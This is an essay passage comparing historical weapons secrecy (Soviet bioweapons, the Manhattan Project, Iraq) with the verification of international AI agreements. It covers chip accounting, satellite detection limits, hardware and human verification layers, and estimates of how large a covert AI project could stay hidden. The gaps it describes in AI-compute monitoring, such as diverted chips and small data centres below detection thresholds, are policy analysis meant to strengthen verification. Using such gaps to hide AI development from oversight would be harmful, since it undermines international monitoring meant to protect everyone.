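While the trilateral process was failing, members of the Convention were negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. That December, less than two hours before a conference of all the members was due to close, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) describes the dismay this caused. The conference adjourned for almost a year, and UNIDIR's *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (2022) dates the end of the negotiations to 2001.

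Members are politically but not legally bound to exchange annual declarations about their biological research. The results show that a duty to report achieves little if nobody checks the reports. Iran has filed only twice since 2011, and both filings were incomplete. Russia files every year and reports "nothing new to declare" about its biological defence research, but it has never disclosed the work at its defence ministry's sites.

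The US State Department (2025) bases part of its case against Russia on these gaps. It judges that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme and that the Soviet one was "absorbed, not dismantled". Its evidence includes the continued renovation of a military research institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, which once worked on biological weapons. Satellite images discussed by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, show large-scale building there that looks consistent with a high-security laboratory, but such a laboratory could be for either defence or attack. In 2024, the United States held no discussions with Russia about the alleged violation.

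The Georgetown University journal article *Biological Weapons Convention* reports that in April 2021 the United States explicitly accused Russia for the first time of maintaining an offensive programme. Russia denies having any stockpile or illegal programme, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that no outsider could know whether the three closed military laboratories were still doing offensive work. The public evidence since then strengthens the suspicion that they are, and intelligence that the State Department hasn't published may support it more strongly.

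In May 2026 Russia's ambassador in Geneva accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. Germany failed to submit its annual declaration that year, for the first time in 40 years. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* presents this as grounds for suspicion. A missing declaration is very weak evidence, but the treaty has no inspectors, so Germany has no agreed way to clear itself.

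Talks on verification have partly resumed. A conference in 2022 set up a working group that could consider anything, including verification and legally binding measures (Dando and Whitby, 2024). In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades.

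Trump gave almost no details of the proposal. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) complained that he had spent less than two minutes on the subject and said little of substance. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged other governments to stop analysing the proposal and use the political opening. That was sensible advice, but it also suggests there was little to analyse. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, welcomed the intention but warned that someone could tamper with the AI doing the checking. Daley's worry that better analysis will extract more secrets from the same data would apply here too.

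The working group is nearly out of time. After its August 2026 session, it had five negotiating days left to finish recommendations for a conference in 2027. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists compliance and verification among the group's seven topics. The clearest progress in August was on another topic, a way to keep members informed about new science. The group met again on 7 December, when the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told it in a video address that biological weapons could cause a catastrophe the world would never recover from (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*).

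### How much of this applies to AI

Soviet leaders had decided to cheat before they signed, whereas the government with the fourfold speed-up signed in good faith and then had an unexpected success. The Soviet case is therefore good evidence of how long a determined violator can conceal a large programme, but much weaker evidence of how an honest state would behave after a breakthrough.

Biological weapons also didn't give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. It remained as vulnerable to American nuclear weapons as before, so its rivals could tolerate failing to catch it. Bush could leave the subject out of the talks at Malta, and Western governments could keep asking about the programme for more than a year while they negotiated about other things. A government that expected a rival's hidden AI system to give that rival a decisive advantage within months would not be willing to wait that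 long.

The other large difference is how long the secret must be kept. Pasechnik defected about fourteen and a half years after the Convention took effect. If the programme had 65,000 staff throughout, they worked about 940,000 person-years before one of them gave an account that moved Western leaders to act. At that rate, a covert AI project employing 500 people for two years, or 1,000 person-years, would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of a similar defection. This is surely too low, because most of the 65,000 knew little about the programme as a whole and Soviet citizens couldn't easily leave the country. If only one in a hundred of them knew enough to matter, and everyone in the AI project does, the chance rises to about 10 per cent. One defection is very weak evidence for any rate, but even the higher figure is too low for a regime to depend on.

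Still, insiders did more than anyone else to expose the programme. The inspectors had no honest declaration to compare with what they saw, so they relied on what Pasechnik and later Alibek had told them. Monitors looking for a hidden speed-up in AI research would be in much the same position, which is a good reason for a regime to protect whistleblowers.

A transparency regime should also encourage early disclosure. In January 1990, Yazov objected that even a little openness would expose earlier lies. By then the Soviet Union had been lying about its compliance with the treaty for fifteen years. The government in the scene hasn't yet lied to anyone, so it can report the speed-up in its next declaration as a success. If it waits two years, it will also have to confess to two years of false reports, and the officials who signed them will have a personal interest in keeping quiet.

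Those officials may not know what they are hiding. Zaikov misled Gorbachev, and the armed forces habitually lied to the Politburo, so a Soviet leader who wanted to tell the truth might not have been able to. A defence ministry with its own AI laboratory could likewise keep a breakthrough from the diplomats who write the declarations, so a rival would want to hear from the laboratory's staff as well as the government.

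Admitting a violation doesn't restore trust by itself. Ten years after Yeltsin's admission, Kelly thought it remotely possible that Russia had ended its programme, but he saw no reason for anyone to believe it without a full account and access to the military sites. A state that confessed to a covert AI project could find it even harder to convince a rival that the project was over. Russia could at least dismantle a production line in front of inspectors, but inspectors who watched a government delete a model couldn't be sure that no copies remained.

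## The secret atomic bomb project and Iraq's weapons programmes

The Soviet Union hid weapons that did not give it a decisive advantage over its rivals. The nearest precedent for hiding a decisive capability is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, although no agreement obliged the United States to tell anyone about it. Iraq's government hid real weapons programmes and then behaved in much the same way after suspending them.

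President Franklin Roosevelt approved a major research project in October 1941, after his scientific adviser, Vannevar Bush, told him that an atomic bomb might decide the war. From the beginning, Roosevelt wanted to keep the project secret from the Soviet Union as well as from Germany. *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945* (Bernstein, 1975) reports that he cut back nuclear exchanges with Britain in December 1942, at the risk of delaying the bomb, partly because he wrongly believed that a treaty required Britain to pass the secrets on to Moscow. In August 1943, he and Winston Churchill agreed that neither country would tell a third anything about the bomb without the other's consent.

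Moscow already had the most important fact, that a bomb was feasible. A British committee had reported this in July 1941 and estimated that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that a spy got the report to Moscow in October 1941, the month Roosevelt approved the American project. Nobody there acted on it. The German army was approaching the capital, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap because the spy's information was too good.

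### A silence in the physics journals

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, reached the same conclusion without spies. He noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing papers on uranium, which had appeared regularly before the war. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he inferred that the work had become secret and that other countries were building an atomic bomb.

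The change was publicly visible. TIME reported that American scientific publications had adopted voluntary censorship and that *The Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. But a journal could shrink for other reasons. Soviet uranium research had nearly stopped too, because the physicists were doing other war work. Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, was protecting ships from mines. Flerov's inference was better than most because he was following one subject closely and knew what research should have been appearing.

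In 1942 Flerov wrote to Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov didn't reply, he wrote to Stalin. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Stalin did order a study of the uranium bomb that September, but Holloway connects the order with intelligence about German work, so although Flerov was right, his letters may have made no difference.

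The censorship also came too late to hide the physics. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, published a paper, after some hesitation, on calculating critical mass, the amount of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. He and a colleague, Otto Frisch, then worked out that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium, not tons. Two Soviet physicists used the same paper to estimate 10 kilograms. A state that started hiding its AI research now would likewise be hiding it from people who had already read the work published up to last year.

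Later in the war, Soviet intelligence became much more detailed. According to Carnegie Corporation's (1995) summary of Holloway's research, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on the method of detonating a plutonium bomb, along with a sketch and the important dimensions. The first Soviet bomb copied that design. Kurchatov couldn't tell his staff where the information came from, so he gained a great reputation for scientific intuition.

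American leaders knew about the spying, though they underestimated it. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, warned Roosevelt in September 1943 that spies were sending vital secrets to Russia. On 31 December 1944 Stimson told him that the Soviets had not yet obtained any real knowledge, although they had had the British report for three years. The two men agreed to say nothing until they could get something substantial in return.

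It is odd that American leaders kept the atomic bomb project secret from the Soviet Union, an ally they knew was stealing its secrets. Bernstein finds no direct evidence of their reasons, but suggests they feared that the Soviets would ask awkward questions and then demand to take part. As long as the project was officially secret, the Soviets couldn't mention it without admitting to espionage.

A similar silence could develop under a transparency regime. If a spy in the laboratory told the rival about the fourfold speed-up, the rival might prefer to copy the method and protect the spy rather than complain about the missing declaration. The regime would then appear to be working, although both governments would know that it wasn't.

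### Bohr's case for telling Stalin

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned about the project when he reached Britain. He soon argued that the Western allies should approach the Soviet Union about controlling the bomb before building it. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) quotes his memorandum of 3 July 1944, which warned that a "perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage.

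In his letter to Roosevelt of 7 September 1944, printed in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985), Niels Bohr explained why he thought the American advantage in atomic weapons would be temporary. Physicists all over the world had understood the principles before the war. Any leaked news of American success had probably made other countries work harder. Once Germany lost, its expertise would be available to all the victors, including the Soviet Union. Bohr suggested that scientists who had known one another before the war might help open the conversation between governments.

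Bohr's argument depended on timing. He wanted governments to consult while they were still allies, because he hoped that early consultation would create the trust needed for everything else. If a state waits to disclose a weapon until it works, what would earlier have been a request for discussion sounds like a threat.

In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he went well beyond a warning and said that safety would require universal access to scientific information and international control of every major technical enterprise, industrial as well as military. Few governments have ever accepted anything like that, and Stalin's was among the least likely to do so.

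Churchill met Bohr in May 1944 and was plainly irritated. According to an article on Hillsdale College's Churchill website, he allegedly told Bohr to stop worrying because the new bomb would just be bigger than existing ones. Roosevelt was charming when he met Bohr on 26 August and appeared to agree with him, and Bohr left believing that he had changed American policy.

Less than four weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb in order to seek international control of it. *The Roosevelt-Churchill ”Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), the text of their agreement, also calls for enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Bernstein concludes that Roosevelt had been humouring Bohr. Roosevelt never acted on Bohr's plan or showed interest in it to his advisers. He did want to know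 how Felix Frankfurter, the Supreme Court judge who had arranged the meeting with Bohr, had heard of the project.

Secrecy also made it hard for the American government to think the question through. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) describes a White House meeting on 22 September. Bush believed that Bohr wanted Britain and America to control the bomb after the war and keep the peace with it, which is nearly the opposite of what Bohr had written. Bush feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, but he didn't say so because a British official was in the room. According to *The Manhattan Project*, he and his deputy, James Conant, had urged Stimson three days earlier to plan for releasing some information, since a free country couldn't keep such a secret for long.

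The Americans even lost their copy of the Hyde Park agreement, misfiling it because its title used the British code name for the bomb. After Roosevelt died, Stimson had to ask London for a photograph of it, which Churchill sent with a covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. A few people knew each part of the policy, and hardly anyone was in a position to question the whole of it.

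### Potsdam and Hiroshima

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory told the government in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years. They predicted that an arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and that other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start. This was a good forecast, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

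The Franck Report said that the way the atomic bomb was first revealed might be fateful. If the United States prepared the bomb in secret and suddenly used it, the report argued, other countries would find it hard to believe that the United States wanted to abolish such weapons. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations.

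But Franck and colleagues also argued for silence if international control was hopeless. In that case, the United States should delay the arms race for as long as possible and use the time to build up a stockpile. Other nations would then join the race reluctantly, without knowing that the bomb worked. The same reasoning for silence would appeal to a government that had made an AI breakthrough and expected the transparency regime to collapse.

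Some of President Truman's advisers wanted to tell Stalin about the bomb. The Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to consider policy on the weapon, eventually recommended telling him, although James Byrnes, who became secretary of state that July, had opposed it. The History Reader's *How Much Did Stalin Know?* says that by early July Stimson saw the coming Potsdam conference as the place to disclose a little about the bomb.

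Truman told Stalin very little about the bomb. On 24 July, after a session of the conference, he walked over to Stalin and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Nobody made an official record, but the State Department's *Editor's Note* reproduces four accounts by American and British participants. Truman recalled Stalin saying that he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, wrote that Stalin seemed to have no idea what Truman was talking about. Churchill, watching from about five yards away, thought Stalin looked delighted. Stalin's interpreter said that Stalin only nodded.

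Stalin almost certainly knew what Truman meant. Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on 10 July (the test took place on 16 July), and Holloway thinks this report probably reached Stalin just before he travelled to Potsdam. Truman's remark was too vague to be useful as a disclosure. Stalin learned very little from it, Truman offered no discussion of what would happen next, and the Americans came away believing that Stalin hadn't understood.

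Hiroshima had a far greater effect on Stalin. Holloway estimates that about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer, were working on the Soviet bomb in early 1945. In May the project's leaders asked for only 400 more at Kurchatov's laboratory. According to three Soviet memoirs, Stalin said at Potsdam that the project would have to speed up, but he did not make it the state's highest priority until 20 August, two weeks after the bombing. By 1951 it employed over 600,000 people, many of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

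Despite years of excellent intelligence on the American bomb, the Soviet Union had only a modest research project until the bombing of Hiroshima prompted a crash programme. The war partly explains this, since the Soviet Union had more urgent uses for its people until May 1945. Still, the case suggests that a rival might do little about a written declaration of an AI speed-up until it saw what the speed-up could achieve. That would reassure a leader worried about setting off a race, but it would make the declaration less effective as a warning.

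### What earlier disclosure could have changed

Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that he largely agreed with Bohr when he began his book on Stalin and the bomb, but disagreed by the time he finished it. He thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever anyone told him, and might well have taken an early disclosure as a threat. He also finds it hard to imagine either Stalin or Truman seeing the bomb as a common danger that called for cooperation.

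Holloway still thinks Truman should have said more at Potsdam. Truman could have told Stalin that each country knew the other was working on a bomb, that the United States intended to use one against Japan, and that they would have to discuss the matter after the war. This might have reduced the bitterness that followed. Between Hiroshima and June 1946, the two governments discussed only the arrangements for a United Nations commission, not what the bomb meant for relations between them.

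Telling Stalin that the project existed would have given him almost no technical help, since he already knew about it. The main risk was that he would start his crash programme earlier. But an announcement in 1944 would probably not have brought the Soviet bomb forward by much, because the Soviet Union was short of uranium as well as people. In August 1945 it didn't know where its uranium would come from, and it found the large deposits in eastern Germany only in 1946.

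Silence didn't gain the United States much either. Byrnes had told Truman that the bomb might let America dictate terms at the end of the war. Stalin expected the Americans to try this and resolved to show that nobody could intimidate him. A Times Higher Education review of Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* reports their view that Hiroshima hardened his policy in the short term. The American monopoly lasted four years. Bohr seems to have been right that the advantage was temporary, though this doesn't show that openness would have led to the agreement he wanted.

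Soviet secrecy also had drawbacks. In January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, after its supporters argued that the Soviet Union might already be in front. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes how Soviet physicists spent years, until early 1954, on a design that could never have worked. The United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until the first test in August 1953, so it assumed that the Soviet Union was working as hard as it could.

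On balance, telling Stalin early looks like a reasonable gamble, though with fairly little to gain. The government in the scene would stand to lose more from a similar gamble. The Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to build a bomb whose design it had already stolen, because it also needed mines, reactors and factories. A rival that worked out the method behind an AI speed-up could run it on chips it already owned.

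### Iraq's hidden programmes

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. It nevertheless came very close to building a nuclear weapon before the Gulf War of 1991, and American intelligence failed to see how large or how advanced the programme was. After Iraq's defeat, the United Nations required it to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent in a new team of inspectors with much greater powers. Iraq still hid parts of the nuclear programme and most of the biological one for several years.

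Those secrets came out in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected after a family dispute. Kamel had been in charge of the weapons programmes, so he knew what the inspectors had missed. Coe and Vaynman call the disclosure a matter of chance, which seems right, and no verification system can rely on a defection like his.

After the American invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons that had been the main public reason for the war. It found none, and concluded that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. It also concluded that Saddam planned to restart them once the United Nations lifted its sanctions, and that Iraq had kept the experts who could do it. In 1997, Iraq would therefore have been truthful in declaring that it had no weapons, but would have omitted or lied about its plan to restart the programmes.

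### Obstruction without weapons

Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after it had suspended its weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on a 2018 study by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, explain that Iraq was worried about what else the inspectors might see. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with the plotters.

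The sites that inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam to open. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The security office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so any inspector who questioned its staff about the concealment could also learn how they kept him safe. In captured recordings of their meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind.

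Post-war investigators preferred a different explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he might still have the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this, and the pattern of obstruction supports them, because Iraq could have bluffed Iran just as well by obstructing inspectors at factories. Saddam may have had both motives. Since the same office handled both concealment and Saddam's protection, outside observers could not have told from the pattern alone which secret Iraq was guarding.

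Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might also be worried about his own safety, but this had little influence. Such a fear would make obstruction much weaker evidence of guilt, as an invented example shows. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Iraq has a weapons programme, and that a guilty government would obstruct inspectors 95 per cent of the time. If an innocent government would do so only 10 per cent of the time, obstruction raises the probability of guilt to 90 per cent. If an innocent government that feared a coup would do so 80 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to 54 per cent.

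Finding nothing gave American intelligence agencies little reason to lower the probability again, because Iraq had been good at hiding things and they expected it to succeed. If the official at 90 per cent thinks that Iraq could hide a real programme from four searches in five, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability only to 88 per cent. Iraq's earlier lies had therefore made its later compliance nearly impossible to demonstrate. Coe and Vaynman report that the American assessments of 1997, 1999 and 2002 relied almost entirely on the presumption that Iraq was hiding something.

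Debs and Monteiro argue that inspectors could not have proved that Iraq was not pursuing weapons. Coe and Vaynman answer that enough inspectors, permanently stationed at every possible site, could have satisfied Washington, and point out that the Iraq Survey Group managed something similar at modest cost. The group's success shows that inspectors with unlimited access could find the truth, but the group worked in an occupied country, after the regime had fallen and Saddam had nothing left to protect.

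Coe and Vaynman say that without the conflict between transparency and security, the United States could have reassured itself and the war would not have happened. That seems too confident, because a government that had spent years trying to overthrow Saddam might have found another reason to continue. Their more limited claim, that the failure of inspections contributed to the war, is easier to accept.

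Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions and had not chosen the inspections. States that negotiate an AI regime could bargain over access in advance, and those with nuclear weapons would be much harder to invade. They could still have a similar dispute if a laboratory turned inspectors away to protect unrelated intelligence work.

### The three cases compared

Insiders exposed much of what the Soviet Union and Iraq were hiding, while the United States announced its own secret by using it.

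| Case | What the state hid | For how long | What revealed it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A biological weapons programme that broke a treaty | About 17 years, from 1975 until Russia's admission in 1992 | Defectors, after an anthrax outbreak had raised suspicion | Russia opened some sites but never its military laboratories, and the distrust has lasted |
| United States | The atomic bomb project | Almost four years from the public, but hardly at all from Soviet intelligence | Spies in private, then Hiroshima in public | Stalin gave the Soviet bomb the highest priority, and the American monopoly ended in 1949 |
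| Iraq | A nuclear programme and a biological one, both suspended by 1996 | The nuclear programme until 1991, with parts of it and most of the biological one hidden until 1995 | Inspections after the Gulf War, then Kamel's defection | Few believed Iraq's later and largely accurate denials, which contributed to the war of 2003 |

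## How a hidden AI breakthrough could be noticed, and how soon

Defectors exposed the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes only after years of concealment, which would be too late for an AI project that needs months. How soon a rival could notice a hidden AI breakthrough depends largely on where it happens. A state might run a covert project at an undeclared site. Or, as in the scene, a laboratory at a declared site might make an unexpected breakthrough while following every compute rule.

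Most verification proposals are designed to detect chips that are hidden or put to a forbidden use. That could expose a covert project, but the laboratory in the scene has neither hidden its chips nor misused them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible checks on a ban on certain AI research, and separates those for finding covert projects from those for watching declared high-risk organisations. Under a ban, inspectors at a declared laboratory at least know what to look for, but under an agreement that only requires reports, they might be looking for a result that nobody had foreseen.

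### Accounting for chips

The most direct way to find a covert project is to count the chips factories have made and check whether the declared sites hold all of them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) favours this approach because large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record each new chip and follow it to a declared site. MIRI suggests that they also install cameras and count components, including defective ones, at each stage of production. It notes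 that China has its own emerging supply chain, which inspectors would also have to cover.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings that house just 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, it attributes about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

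Sales records also go out of date when buyers resell the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations provide evidence for nearly 300,000, less than half of the median estimate.

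A large data centre also needs a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size fits in a fairly small building, so its cooling plant looks unusually large. In the test behind this figure, software that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The test was very small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a 1-megawatt site has the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-metre container.

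These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state would struggle to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that rivals couldn't completely rule it out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, roughly the output of a small power station. It also reports that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same compute would need only about a quarter of the power after three years, which would make it harder to spot.

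### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what states do with AI chips, three using hardware and three relying on people. Each, if fully developed, is meant to verify compliance even when the others fail. The paper covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

Security features built into AI chips could record traces of what the chips compute, and inspectors could analyse these without seeing the model or its data. This would give the most detailed view of any layer. Some of the necessary features, such as a start-up check that nobody has altered the chip's software, are already common because they protect against hackers. But nobody has yet worked out how to verify a chip's entire workload this way. A state would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer,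 and might have to replace older chips.

Network taps would intercept the data that chips send one another and compare it with what the operator has declared. Engineers could fit some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest would need redesigned equipment. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how inspectors could use all the traffic inside a cluster to show that the cluster did the declared work and nothing else.

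Analog sensors would measure physical quantities such as power use. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which could supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares work that used 6 million of them. Inspectors re-run samples of that work on a separate cluster that both sides trust, and the results match. If the power readings suggest that the chips ran for 7 million chip-hours, the operator would have to explain the extra million. Before inspectors could do this, somebody would have to build the trusted clusters and tamper-proof enclosures, and find a reliable way to predict how much power a given job should use.

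Taps and sensors work only where somebody has installed them, so they can't observe an undeclared site. They help indirectly, by making it harder for a state to use declared chips for undeclared work.

The layers that rely on people can cover hidden sites as well as declared ones, and could start much sooner. Whistleblower programmes would let staff report violations confidentially. Interviewers could look for inconsistencies between colleagues' accounts. Intelligence agencies already monitor unilaterally, including by hacking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that these human sources could be ready in less than a year.

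How well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, so it is unclear. Better lie detectors might help interviewers, although Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them. One of the forecasters behind Plan A thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that AI would produce good lie detectors if development paused at the level of top human experts. Those detectors would be useful later in an agreement but not at the start.

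Baker and colleagues were fairly optimistic that states could eventually have all six layers, but expected that the hardware layers could still be circumvented until researchers had made substantial progress. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that the technology for monitoring declared data centres would take one to two years to prepare. A regime that began now would therefore have to rely mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

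### The covert project in Plan A

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, contains the most detailed public estimate of what a covert project could achieve. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, find existing ones through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and move them to licensed data centres that each side could audit.

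According to Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, the forecasters expect this to account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. At that rate, if the two governments did it today, they would miss about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips, compared with about a million in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate. Auditors with access to company records should do better than researchers working from public sources, so 98.5 per cent isn't unreasonable, but it is a forecast about a search that nobody has attempted.

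AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes a scenario branch in which China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half, or 100 million, go to AI research. Declared research therefore has about 200 times as much compute as the covert project.

Another of the forecasters' estimates makes the gap look smaller. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, they estimate how much of the world's AI compute China could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began a competent effort to divert chips a year before the agreement. Their 80 per cent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would reduce the 200-fold gap to about 67-fold. The estimate doesn't allow for the chance that somebody finds the project later. The forecasters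 say that members of their team had different intuitions about covert projects, and that they remain very uncertain.

A covert project becomes more dangerous as building AI takes less compute. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, it falls 200-fold in about five years. The project could then do with 500,000 chips roughly what declared research could do with 100 million at the start of that period.

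The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the study's exact result as 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. It also cites a newer estimate based on the price of running openly available models, which fell by a factor of 3.2 a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of two to six a year.

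MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets much higher figures by measuring how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability level falls. It estimates a 16-fold or 60-fold fall per year, depending on how one combines the data, and the author expects about 20-fold over the following year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a 200-fold gain |
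|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, low end | 2-fold | 7.6 years |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 5.4 years |
| Price of running open models | 3.2-fold | 4.5 years |
| International AI Safety Report, high end | 6-fold | 3.0 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.9 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.3 years |

This range is very wide, and much depends on the number. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments would have to keep lowering their compute thresholds as efficiency improved, and that small, unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough to train dangerous models.

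However, a covert project that reached the level from which declared research started would still be behind if it merely followed the declared projects, because they would also use better methods and would probably keep adding chips. The danger is greater if an agreement holds declared projects below a ceiling, as Plan A does, because a covert project then only needs to pass the ceiling to take the lead.

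One reader of *AI 2040* objected that the covert project seemed implausibly slow. In the scenario, the pause takes full effect in 2030, and an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence in about 2031. Yet the covert project doesn't build it until about 2044. The reader couldn't see why the project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially since Plan A requires laboratories to publish their research and the project could read nearly all of it.

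One of the authors replied that compute drives much of the progress in AI, and the covert project would have very little. A rough calculation shows how this could produce such a long delay. If the speed of research rose with the square root of compute, a project with a two-hundredth of the chips would work about 14 times as slowly, and one year's work would take 14 years. With 1.5 million chips, it would take about eight. (The forecasters' own model is more elaborate.)

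The author accepted that published algorithms would help a covert project, and said this was a major reason Plan A would get most of its progress from adding chips. A covert project can copy a better algorithm but not a hundred million chips. The plan would also restrict research on algorithms, so there would be less to copy.

Some evidence suggests that copied methods would be less useful to a small project. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated efficiency gains to two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more at larger scales. But a project with 500,000 H100s would be large. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 10²⁷ operations in two months. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above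 limits of between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, so the project could reach even the highest limit. It could presumably benefit from most of today's methods. The argument that smaller projects would gain less from copying works better for future methods that need even more compute.

Researchers also disagree about how many discoveries a covert project could make on its own. MIRI cites early research in which about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s to develop and test. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute. Both findings could be right, because the two-thirds figure gives a minor trick the same weight as the transformer. A covert project might make many small improvements but struggle to find the next big one.

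### Signs of a breakthrough at a declared site

None of these estimates apply to the laboratory in the scene. Even if all three hardware layers worked perfectly, they would show that the laboratory had complied.

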